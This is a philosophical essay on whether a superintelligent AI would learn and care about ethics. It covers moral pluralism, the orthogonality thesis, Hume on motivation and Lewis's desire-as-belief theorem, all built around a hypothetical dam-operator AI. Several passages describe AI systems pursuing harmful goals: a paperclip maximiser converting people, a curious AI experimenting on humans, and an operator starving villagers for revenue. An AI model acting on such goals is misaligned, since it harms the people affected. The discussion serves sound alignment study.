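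Anyone who doubted the early geometers' formula for the volume of a cone could test it with water, since exactly three full cones fill a cylinder of the same base and height. Ethics seems to lack a comparable test, and nobody has described one for the right to property. Davidad thinks that scientific methods, which rely on repeatable conditions and observation from outside, may be badly suited to moral questions. He also believes that language models are better than most people at simulating what others experience. If so, they may learn more about what hurts people, but they would still have to decide how much one person's pain counts against another person's freedom.

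Some moral realists argue by analogy with mathematics. They say a machine able to outwit humanity would have to know calculus and some facts about what is possible or necessary, such as that there can be no married bachelors. Nobody learns these facts by seeing or touching them. If a powerful mind can reach them by reasoning, these realists argue, it would be strange if it could not reach moral facts too.

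Supporters of this view can add an example from Derek Parfit, which Petersen discusses. A man cares about all his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, yet his preference seems crazy, and Parfit concludes that even an ultimate aim can be irrational. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Petersen is answering, accepts that the man may lack some sensitivity to objective reasons. But he replies that the man could still be highly intelligent, because he could be excellent at getting what he wants.

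The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to correcting mistakes. An operator that got its arithmetic wrong would predict the wrong lake level, and its next reading would expose the error. If it wrongly believed that the villagers' thirst did not matter, its predictions about the lake and the cisterns would be just as accurate. Training that rewards prediction would correct the arithmetic but not the moral error. A realist may reply that reasoning does more than remove errors in prediction, and that a sufficiently clear mind simply sees that suffering is bad. That may be true, but the realist then has to explain why a mind intelligent enough to predict lake levels would also see this.

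### Values that do not fit together

Queloz raises a different worry, drawn from pluralism, that truths about values may not cohere. This difficulty lies in the moral truths themselves, so it would remain however intelligent the searcher was. Pluralists hold that some values are incompatible, so that people can fully realise one only by giving up some of another. They also hold that many values are incommensurable, because no common unit measures them and no general rule ranks them.

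The incompatibility that matters most here would remain even if people had more time and money. Security and privacy conflict in this way, because lasting gains in one come at the expense of the other, and better tools would not change that. Queloz borrows a contrasting case, in which someone cannot be both a jackhammer operator and a concert pianist only because of how present-day jackhammers work. A gentler tool might remove that problem. A single person can face the lasting kind of conflict alone, for instance if he admires both the ancient ideal of excellence and the Christian ideal of humility.

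Incommensurable values can still be compared. Queloz follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that comparing two things does not require a common unit of measurement. Someone can have good reasons for putting privacy first in one case and security first in another, without having a formula that would have given both answers.

Queloz's objection rests on the claim that a conflict between two duties may not be a sign of error, whereas a conflict between two beliefs about geography is. Suppose the operator ought to release water because the villagers are thirsty, and ought to keep it because it promised that water to a farmer. On Queloz's account, these claims can both be true. The operator may release the water, but its promise will still give it reason to apologise to the farmer and compensate him. If it treated the conflict as an error and deleted the promise, its picture of its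 obligations would be more coherent but less accurate.

Gaps in the data are a problem for the same reason. Rescher's tic-tac-toe player could recover a missing fact because the remaining facts described the same x. Suppose a learner's data contain a lot about liberty and equality but nothing about loyalty. If loyalty is a distinct value, the learner cannot work out what friends owe one another from what it knows about liberty and equality.

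Queloz gives reasons why facts should fit together when values do not. He quotes Thomas Nagel, who observed that evaluative beliefs do not try to describe a single world. He also quotes a joint essay in which David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argued that ethics has no hidden level like the one chemists and physicists explore, so a simple theory has nothing to uncover. Some philosophers doubt that even the sciences form one system. Nancy Cartwright pictures them as a loose bunch of balloons, but she ties each balloon to the same material world. Queloz suggests that moral values come from many different traditions, and that anyone who thinks they form a perfect system should explain how history produced it.

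Kantians, like utilitarians, deny that such conflicts are irreducible. They would argue that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so when two duties conflict, at least one was never a real duty. On either view, the operator's regret about the farmer is evidence about its feelings, not about ethics. Pluralists have not refuted these positions, and a mind searching for ethical truth would have to settle the dispute before it could rely on coherence. It could not use coherence to settle the dispute without assuming the answer.

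Queloz notes, citing Sophie Grace Chappell, that pluralism is compatible with moral realism, since there may be many moral truths that conflict with one another. Queloz also says only that ethics is partly unsystematic, and coherence has surely done some good in ethics. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan (2023)*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes people who believed in kindness and freedom but accepted slavery, and who later noticed the contradiction and gave up slavery.

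Pluralists can agree that this corrected an error, since a person who stops defending slavery loses nothing of value. A searching mind therefore has to tell such errors from genuine conflicts. It will discard the promise to the farmer if it resolves every conflict, and keep slavery if it resolves none. Deciding which conflicts to resolve takes some moral judgement, which the demand for coherence does not supply.

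Davidad could accept much of this. In *Dialogue*, he describes good as a correct way of taking in information and making decisions, an important part of which is handling ethical trade-offs well. Such a process need not turn all values into one system. But if pluralists are right, two agents could follow it and reasonably decide differently about the village and the farmer. Davidad would then have to give up his claim that searches converge, at least for hard cases.

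Queloz describes Kaleido, an AI model that can represent a conflict between values without resolving it. Sorensen and colleagues trained it on about 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 situations. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations, removes irrelevant and repeated ones, and scores how relevant each remaining one is and whether it supports or opposes the act. Honesty and the friend's well-being can both appear, on opposite sides. Kaleido thus preserves conflicts that some models are supposed to represent but lose by averaging over their data or filtering out inconsistencies.

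But GPT-4 generated the examples, so Kaleido's relevance scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in that situation. Queloz distinguishes this likelihood from the value's importance to the person who has to act. By using Kaleido, the operator might learn that thirst and promises both bear strongly on its choice, but it would still have to decide between them. Kaleido also could not use coherence to supply a consideration missing from its training data.

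### From finding a truth to acting on it

Suppose a mind discovered that it ought to open the gates. Motivational internalists, who hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, would expect the mind to have at least some motivation to open them. Davidad distinguishes understanding what good is from reliably acting on it, and claims only that the first makes the second much easier to achieve. A reader's comment below *Dialogue* raises the worry that a model may know what good means and not care.

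According to *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, davidad thinks current models are already in the "Good" attractor basin, like a ball on the inside slope of a bowl, and would become better by improving themselves. Vendrov finds this change of mind strange and thinks people have discussed it too little. In a dialogue with Vals, davidad says that language models scaled up to superintelligence would be unlikely to kill everyone.

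But a system that improves itself keeps the changes it judges to be improvements by its existing standards. It may well become better if being good is one of those standards, but if it only knows what good is, self-improvement could improve that knowledge without changing its aims.

In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung explains that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis must hold that moral knowledge limits which final goals a system can have. He reports Müller and Cannon's argument that even humans can reconsider their goals by asking whether they are reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligence might do the same. People do this, but it is unclear whether they are using moral knowledge alone or a wish to be decent that they already had.

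Petersen addresses that problem, starting with Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns all available resources, including people, into paperclips. Petersen points out that this goal is much too vague to program. Programmers would have to specify whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is twenty nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap at once, or if no paper is left to clip. Since nobody could write down all the answers beforehand, the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

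David Hume's view of motivation seems to make it impossible for a machine to learn a better final goal. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen answers that overall coherence can serve as the standard. He argues that coherence is definite enough to guide revision but too formal to be a goal itself. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he seems to have found a better goal, and "happiness" is too vague to have been the fixed goal he was pursuing before.

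For a worked version, Petersen turns to a proposal by Daniel Dewey that Bostrom favours, in which the machine averages over its guesses about what it should value. Written as a formula, the idea is:

$$\bar{U}(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \text{ is right} \mid w)\,U_i(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible state of the world, each $U_i$ is a candidate way of scoring such states, and $P$ is the probability the machine assigns to that candidate. Suppose the operator is 80 per cent confident in a score that counts only electricity revenue, and 20 per cent confident in one that counts the villagers' health. Keeping the gates shut scores 10 on the first and −50 on the second, so its weighted average is 8 − 10 = −2. Opening them scores 0 on both, so the operator opens them, even though it thinks revenue is probably all that matters.

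In this design, a belief about what is valuable changes what the machine pursues, but only because the designers built it to pursue whatever it judges to be right. They also have to supply the criterion for a "right" score, and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify one. Averaging also requires a common scale, since the operator has to know that the harm to the villagers is five times as large as the gain in revenue. Pluralists doubt that such a scale exists for all values.

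Petersen then argues that a machine seeking coherent goals would come to respect other people's goals:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who shares the indifference to future Tuesdays and books painful Tuesday surgery to save on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will try to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag herself there.
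2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The same kind of connection runs backwards, to the people who designed the machine and gave it its goal.
4. Those people are connected to others in the same way, so there is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's.
5. Reconciling everyone's goals in order to settle one's own is, or is very close to, ethical reasoning.

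On this account, the machine would work out why people want paperclips and would make only useful ones. The weakest part of the account is the step from the designers' goals to everyone else's. The designers' goals help the machine understand its instructions because the designers wrote them. A stranger's goals usually don't help with this, so the machine has no need to adopt them in order to understand its instructions. The lack of a sharp line between the designers and everyone else doesn't support the step much, because the machine could give people less weight the more distantly they were connected to it, and a village far downstream might get almost none.

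Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument depends on many plausible claims all being true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, including its alloy and dimensions, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal and coherence would not restrain it.

### Musk's curious AI

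When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, a goal that seemed to make ethical learning unnecessary. He said such an AI would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good could easily become the opposite.

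Musk expects the AI to preserve people because they are interesting, which is a form of instrumental care. He does not claim that it would discover ethical truths. In a reply to Musk, Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm as a result. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about people and then lose interest in them. An operator that was merely curious about the village might shut the gates to see what happened.

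Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. A system might explore the jungles of Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because empty space is the easiest thing to know completely. Alexander finds little evidence that training an AI to be good can flip it into the opposite, noting that ChatGPT's training against Nazism simply made it refuse to praise Hitler. If goals did flip, a curious AI could come to prefer dull moon rocks to people.

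Alexander hopes that in the distant future an AI will reason about morality better than people do, starting from an instruction to be moral in the sense the word has in human literature. For now, he would build AIs that follow orders, because an owner who orders such an AI to be curious can still order it to stop. In his plan, the instruction gives the AI its motive to be moral, and the search for coherence improves how it acts on that motive.

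Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about AI risk, make a similar argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI to seek truth does not reliably make it care about truth. Their example is xAI's model Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. This shows that an instruction can have effects its writers did not intend. The example is weaker evidence about an AI that does seek truth, because asking for politically incorrect claims is not the same as training for accuracy.

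Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. A defender of Musk could reply that such an AI would look for moral truths too, and it might well find them. But if it wanted only to know things, learning what it ought to do would give it no motive to do it.

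## The view that knowing and caring are separate

The Scottish philosopher David Hume did the most to develop the idea that a mind could learn what it ought to do and have no motive to do it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant any desire or aversion, even a very mild one.

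### Hume on reason and passion

Hume argues that reasoning influences what a person does only when it bears on something he already cares about. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle his debt, and the arithmetic would not influence him otherwise. Reasoning about causes works the same way. A person can learn from it which events cause which others, but if he is indifferent to all of them, their connection cannot matter to him. On this account, an operator that wants revenue can use the fact that rain raises the lake, but it has a use for the fact that shut gates empty the cisterns only if it wants something that the cisterns affect.

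Hume infers that because reason alone cannot move someone to act, it cannot hold back a passion either. To stop someone from acting on a passion, reason would have to supply an opposing impulse, and anything that can do that could also move him to act by itself. The inference is sound if reason cannot motivate by itself, but philosophers like McDowell deny that premise.

Hume's other argument is that a passion does not represent anything. A man's anger does not represent the world, any more than his thirst or his height does. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth, so no passion can be false. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or when someone acting on it chooses means that will not work. Someone who wants a fruit for its taste will stop wanting it when he learns that it tastes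 bad. Hume thinks that without an error of this kind, no preference is contrary to reason, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He says the same of a man who would accept his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, so he is not claiming that people are selfish.

Many people would say that simply knowing that a stranger was suffering has moved them, without any passion. Hume answers that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. He is probably right about many cases, but his answer makes his view hard to refute, because he can classify any unemotional motive as a calm passion.

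### Direction of fit

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing looks wrong, since people are usually angry at someone about something, but his modern followers do not need it. They can say that a belief and a desire may represent the same state of affairs but differ in what happens when the world fails to match. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

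Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, whereas desires move people to change the world to match them. Michael Smith, who defends a Humean theory of motivation in *The Moral Problem* (1994), explains the difference by what each state tends to do. The operator's belief that the cisterns are full tends to disappear when the operator sees that they are empty, but a desire for them to be full tends to remain and to dispose the operator to fill them.

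Smith then argues that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that persists when the world does not match it and moves the person to make the world match. Such a state is a desire, so there is no motivation without desire. The argument covers only reasons that motivate. Lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the example of someone standing on another person's foot. He has a reason to get off, whatever he wants, but he may stay there because he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this does.

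In *A treatise of humean nature*, Neil Sinhababu defends the stronger claim that reasoning can produce a new desire only if one of its premises is already a desire. On this view, the operator could reason from wanting the villagers to live to wanting the gates open, but it could not reach that desire by reasoning from the cistern readings alone.

Smith's opponents can reply that a single state might have both directions of fit, towards different things. A kind person's recognition that the villagers need water could fit the fact that they are thirsty and also move her to bring them some. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions philosophers who treat moral judgements as a third category, with features of both beliefs and desires. Humeans usually answer that a depressed person may still judge that she ought to help after losing all inclination to do it, which suggests that the judgement and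 the inclination were separate states all along.

But depression is evidence about people, and a machine could be built differently. In active inference, the theory behind Laukkonen and colleagues' account of boundless care, the same expectation can work as a belief or a desire, depending on how the system is designed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes another argument for Hume's side. If beliefs alone could motivate people, those with the same beliefs should have the same motives, but they often don't. Hume's opponents answer that a person who seems to share the beliefs but lacks the motive must have missed something. This is hard to check in people, since no two believe exactly the same things. It is easier in machines, where a designer can give two agents the same model.

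### Two agents with opposite goals

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, keeps what an agent believes apart from what it values. Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, gives a standard formula for how much an agent values the prospect that *A* is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,u(w)$$

Here each $w$ is a complete way the world could be, $P(w \mid A)$ is how probable the agent thinks that world is if *A* is true, and $u(w)$ is how much the agent values that world. $P$ comes from the agent's world model and $u$ from its goal.

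Suppose the operator's model gives a 90 per cent chance of full cisterns if it opens the gates and a 10 per cent chance if it keeps them shut. An operator that scores full cisterns as 1 and empty ones as 0 values opening the gates at 0.9 and keeping them shut at 0.1, so it opens them. A second operator uses the same forecasts but scores outcomes by $-u$. It values opening the gates at −0.9 and keeping them shut at −0.1, so it keeps them shut. A more accurate model would make the first operator better at supplying the village and the second better at keeping it dry.

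The two operators need to know the same things about the village. An agent that wanted to maximise the villagers' suffering would have to learn what hurts them, how quickly thirst becomes dangerous, and which households have infants. This makes it hard to infer kindness from a detailed understanding of suffering. Such understanding may be evidence that suffering matters to the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants more or less of it.

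Someone who thinks that full understanding constrains an agent's values will object that the formula assumes its conclusion, because it allows any $u$ to go with any $P$. The assumption is correct for simple machines, at least. A programmer can reverse the sign of a chess program's scores, and the program will search the same tree of moves for the quickest way to lose. But chess programs do not understand anyone's suffering, so the objector can still argue that knowing and caring are not separate in richer minds.

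The models would also stay identical only under special conditions. Agents that learn by acting gather different data when they act differently, so an operator that keeps shutting the gates will learn more about droughts than one that keeps opening them. Each operator would have to predict its own future releases of water, and those predictions would differ. Some goals concern knowledge itself, and an operator that wanted to know as little as possible about the river could hardly keep a good model of it for long. Because of these exceptions, careful statements of the view cover nearly any goal rather than every goal.

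### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* gave this view its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, on which possible agents can lie almost anywhere. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition does not include moral insight, so a critic cannot refute the thesis by showing that a wise being would be good.

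Bostrom notes that Hume's theory would support the thesis, because if beliefs cannot motivate an agent by themselves, it doesn't matter which beliefs a superintelligence acquires. But he argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong, since some of an agent's standing desires could be strong enough to override whatever motivation its beliefs produce. The operator might feel some motivation to open the gates as soon as it understood that the villagers were thirsty, but keep the gates shut because it wanted revenue more.

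Stuart Armstrong argued for the thesis by setting out what its opponents would have to believe, including that nobody could build a general-purpose planner and then use it for a purpose of their own. If a planner can work out how to fill the cisterns, it can very probably work out how to empty them, and its owner can ask for either plan. An opponent might reply that any planner clever enough to outwit people would have acquired aims of its own while it learned. That could be true of the planners people manage to build, but it wouldn't show that an equally clever planner without such aims is impossible.

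People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims:

1. Minds that combine great intelligence with nearly any final goal are possible.
2. The highly intelligent minds that come to exist are likely to have goals unconnected with anyone's welfare.
3. Present training methods produce such minds.

The opposite-goals argument and Armstrong's planner bear on what is possible, but they are very little help in judging what is likely, which depends on how minds come to have their goals. Even if a car maker offers every engine in every colour, most of the fast cars on the road may be red. The name "orthogonality" may encourage people to confuse possibility with likelihood, because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated" in statistics.

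Bostrom does not think all goals are equally likely. He argues that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips, than one with human values. Other pressures may favour kinder goals. Nearly all developers want to avoid building an AI that kills them, and if Sutskever is right about human empathy, the most efficient way to predict social beings may be to share some of their responses. Competition between AI systems would favour other goals, such as staying in operation. Any of these pressures could produce a strong correlation between intelligence and certain goals, though exceptions would still be possible. Davidad, for example, holds that clever minds without moral ability are possible but that efficient learning does not produce them.

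Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a stronger claim, that an agent can be designed to pursue a strange goal without being any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. If he is right, there is one less reason to think such agents would be rare, though it doesn't follow that they are likely. Petersen's argument about vague goals challenges this claim. If an agent has to learn what its goal is by making all its aims cohere, some goals may be much harder to combine with high intelligence than they look.

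The third claim, about present training, has to be tested by experiments on particular systems. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, for one, denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. A language model first learns to predict human writing and then learns to produce answers people approve of, so its goals are not picked at random from all possible goals. Anyone who makes the third claim has to describe what this training does to the network.

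### Motivational internalism and the amoralist

Motivational internalists hold that moral judgement always brings motivation with it. If they are right, knowing and caring are less separate than Hume thought. Bromwich (2013) says that internalism captures the common thought that people test whether someone really believes an act is right by seeing whether he is moved to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when people change their moral judgements, their motives usually change too. A woman who thinks she ought to keep a promise feels moved to keep it, and if she comes to think she ought to help a stranger instead, she is ordinarily moved to do that.

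Internalism is difficult to combine with two other attractive claims. Finlay's article describes the ways out of the resulting conflict, which is between these three:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements necessarily motivate.
- No belief motivates anyone without a separate desire.

Externalists reject the second claim and hold that moral judgements motivate only people who have some relevant desire, such as a wish to do right. Non-cognitivists reject the first. They think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude against it, so the speaker has some motive to avoid it. McDowell and Thomas Nagel reject the third, and only their answer helps those who expect caring to come from knowledge. If the non-cognitivists are right, internalism is true, but the operator could know every fact about the valley without ever forming the attitude that counts as a moral judgement.

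The usual counterexample is the amoralist, a rational person who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Suppose a man agrees that he ought to send money to flood victims and can explain why, but has no inclination to send any. He is not depressed or confused, and he pursues his other plans energetically. *Motivação moral* (2022), a survey of the debate, explains that externalists think such a person is possible because they deny that moral judgement implies motivation. Psychologists have looked for real examples among people with psychopathy.

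Internalists often reply that the man does not make real moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that someone like this uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. An AI trained on human writing could well be doing the same when it produces the sentence "the gates ought to be open". But the reply does not fit every amoralist. An amoralist might argue well that a practice all his neighbours accept is wrong and not care about that either, and then he cannot be reporting their opinions.

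Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who carries a device that lets her name the colour of any object correctly. Smith thinks it is at least disputable whether she has fully mastered colour words, and that the amoralist's mastery of moral words is disputable in the same way. Both sides can agree that the two apply their words correctly every time, so their accuracy cannot settle the dispute.

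Smith defends a weaker form of internalism, on which someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for people who lose their motivation through despair or exhaustion. He argues that externalists can explain why a good person's motives reliably follow her judgements only by attributing to her a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith regards this desire as a kind of fetish, because good people care directly about their friends, honesty and people in distress. Externalists can answer that good people have both kinds of concern, and that the general desire motivates someone who has just changed her mind about what is right and does not yet care much about her new cause.

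None of this shows that good prediction leads to care. If only those who are moved make real moral judgements, a machine could predict moral talk perfectly without making any. Smith's weaker form of internalism allows that an agent could judge rightly and remain unmoved because it is practically irrational. Such an agent could still be very good at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. To contradict the orthogonality thesis, an internalist would have to show that every sufficiently capable mind must make real moral judgements, and that the resulting motives would usually outweigh its other motives.

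J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that philosopher-kings can be trusted with unlimited power because knowing the Good ensures that they will pursue it. Mackie thought that objective values would need the same power over anyone who knew them, and he concluded that there are none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers today agree that understanding what morality requires would not produce a motive that overrides all others.

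### Lewis's theorem

David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) begins with a challenge to Humeans. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an affable and fair-minded old friend, and Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. One member reluctantly votes for Meane because he believes that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. He seems to have let a belief overrule his desires. Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold, that the voter has a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and that Humeans never claimed that only warm desires move people.

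This resembles Hume's appeal to calm passions and is open to the same complaint. But Lewis also has a mathematical argument against one version of the opposing view. In the sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1999), he takes Hume to mean that belief is the slave of desire, and he measures both by degree. On the view he attacks, a rational agent desires something exactly to the degree that it believes the thing to be good. If $G$ is the proposition that $A$ is good, the view is that this equation holds for every $A$, however the agent's beliefs change:

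$$V(A) = P(G)$$

Let $A$ be the proposition that another company's dam upstream will open tonight. The operator thinks this as likely as not, and also thinks it as likely as not that it would be good. It puts the chance that at least one of $A$ and $G$ is true at 75 per cent. Its confidence is then spread evenly over four cases:

| Case | Probability at first | Probability after learning "A or G" |
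|---|---|---|
| The dam opens, and that is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The dam opens, and that is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The dam stays shut, and opening would have been good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The dam stays shut, and opening would not have been good | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose the operator assigns fixed values to worlds: 1 to any world in which the dam opens and this is good, and 0 to any world in which it opens and this is not good. The value of $A$ is the average over the cases in which the dam opens, so it is (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.5. The probability of $G$ is also 0.5, so the equation holds.

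Then a reliable engineer tells the operator that "A or G" is true, without telling it which. The operator rules out the last case and scales up the probabilities of the other three. The probability of $G$ rises to 0.67, but the value of $A$ is still 0.5 because the two cases in which the dam opens remain equally likely. The operator is now more confident that the dam's opening would be good, but it does not want the dam to open any more than before.

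The mismatch can also go the other way. If the engineer had ruled out only the third case, the probability of $G$ would have fallen to 0.33 and the value of $A$ would again have stayed at 0.5. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that replacing the exact equation with near-equality or proportionality therefore doesn't help.

In general, $V(A)$ is calculated on the assumption that $A$ is true, so learning $A$ cannot change it as long as the values of worlds stay fixed. By the equation, learning $A$ must then leave the probability of $G$ unchanged too, so $A$ and $G$ must be independent. They are independent in the first column of the table, but ordinary updating makes them dependent in the second.

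### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaces the probability of $G$ with the probability of $G$ given $A$, which in the example is 0.5 both before and after the engineer's news, so it always matches the value of $A$. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to a much more ambitious view, on which all rational agents want the same objective good. He argued only against a weaker view, on which an agent's desires follow from its beliefs but two equally rational and well-informed agents may still want different things.

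Campbell replies that Price's equation does not require the same good for everyone, because each agent may have a different proposition in the role of "something good happens". If he is right, Price has a consistent theory that Lewis should have counted as anti-Humean. But the theory then gives little reason to expect the operator to help the village. The operator's proposition could be "revenue is high", and its desires would follow its beliefs perfectly while it kept the gates shut.

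Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. He shows that if desire matched belief in goodness, the probability that $A$ is good would have to be the conditional probability that something good happens given $A$. The four cases in the table treat $G$ as an ordinary proposition that can be true or false independently of $A$, and Campbell says the thesis rules this out. He admits that Lewis could have replied with his earlier argument that, in general, no proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional one. Campbell regards that argument as controversial, but if it is correct, the thesis fails for a different reason.

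Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that the anti-Humean could measure desire with causal decision theory instead. On this theory, the value of $A$ depends on what would happen if $A$ were made true, rather than on what is probably the case if $A$ is in fact true. Robert Williams illustrates the difference with Kennedy's assassination. If Oswald did not in fact shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived. On the causal theory, learning that $A$ is true can change how much an agent values it, so Lewis's proof fails at that step.

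Robert Williams shows that the problem returns in two common formulations of causal decision theory. When an agent already knows all the relevant causal facts, for example, the two kinds of supposition give the same probabilities, and a version of Lewis's argument applies again. One formulation avoids the problem, but he thinks it has other faults. He would rather question whether every update Lewis allows is a rational way to learn. Perhaps nobody could learn just "A or G" without changing any other opinion about what is good. Byrne and Hájek make two other suggestions: the result may apply only to extremely idealised agents, and decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe.

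The engineer's news oddly mixes fact and evaluation. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) separates them by describing each world as a pair, a complete set of plain facts and a complete set of facts about what is good. If an agent treats the two kinds of fact as independent and learns only plain facts, its confidence in $G$ never changes, and desire can equal belief without contradiction.

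This removes the contradiction but undermines the hope that better prediction leads to care. If plain facts never affect the operator's confidence that opening the gates would be good, then learning that the villagers are dying of thirst would not affect it either. Bradley and List think the least objectionable form of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts, which would already include the thirst. They also allow that a defender could accept that facts bear on goodness and give up the fixed values instead. Their example is a decathlete who is good at the high jump and bad at sprinting. She would prefer a standard of athletic excellence that favours jumpers, but if she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might prefer a different one. Similarly, an agent's view of how good a whole world is could reasonably change with its beliefs about the facts.

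Bradley and Stefánsson go further in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which measures how welcome the news of $A$ would be. As an agent becomes more certain of something, it counts less as news, so its value ought to move towards that of an empty truth such as "it will rain or it won't". This conflicts with Lewis's assumption that learning $A$ doesn't change its value. The table avoids the conflict only by stipulating that the values of worlds stay fixed. Bradley and Stefánsson still reject the simple equation, because they have a separate counterexample to any version with only two levels of goodness.

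They defend the view, which Broome (1991) proposed in *Desire, belief and expectation*, that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness. Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. The averaging design that Petersen took from Dewey works the same way. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's view is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

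Lewis's theorem therefore rules out only a narrow claim. If the values of complete worlds stay fixed, no fixed proposition "A is good" can have a probability that equals every rational agent's desire for $A$ through every ordinary change of belief. Hájek and Pettit note that the theorem can be avoided if what counts as good varies with the agent's own state of mind, although Lewis thought that such a victory would be too easy to celebrate. The theorem also does not refute Price's conditional version, Broome's expected goodness, or the ordinary internalist claim that moral judgement brings *some* motivation. Lewis wrote that he was defending Hume against "one sort of opponent", and his theorem does not show that knowing and caring are separate in general.

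Even if the equation had survived, it would not have refuted the view that knowing and caring are separate. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it concerns what rationality requires, not what motivates actual people, and they quote Smith's remark that Humeans can accept such requirements. A machine could violate these requirements and still forecast a river extremely well.

### Effective and ethical regulators

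Engineers also separate knowing from caring. In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, a regulator is anything that keeps another system in a desired condition, as the operator does with the lake. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. "Good" here means only effective. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), Mick Ashby set out to remove the ambiguity of the word "good".

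He lists six requirements for an effective regulator: a clear purpose, the truth about past and present, a variety of possible actions, the ability to predict their effects, the intelligence to choose between them, and influence over the system. An ethical regulator needs three more, which are ethical rules in a definite order of priority, the integrity of all its parts, and transparency. An operator that only has to keep the lake at the right level can do without these. Ashby combines the requirements in a formula:

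$$\text{Effectiveness} = \text{Purpose} \times \text{Truth} \times (\text{Variety} - \text{Ethics}) \times \text{Predictability} \times \text{Intelligence} \times \text{Influence}$$

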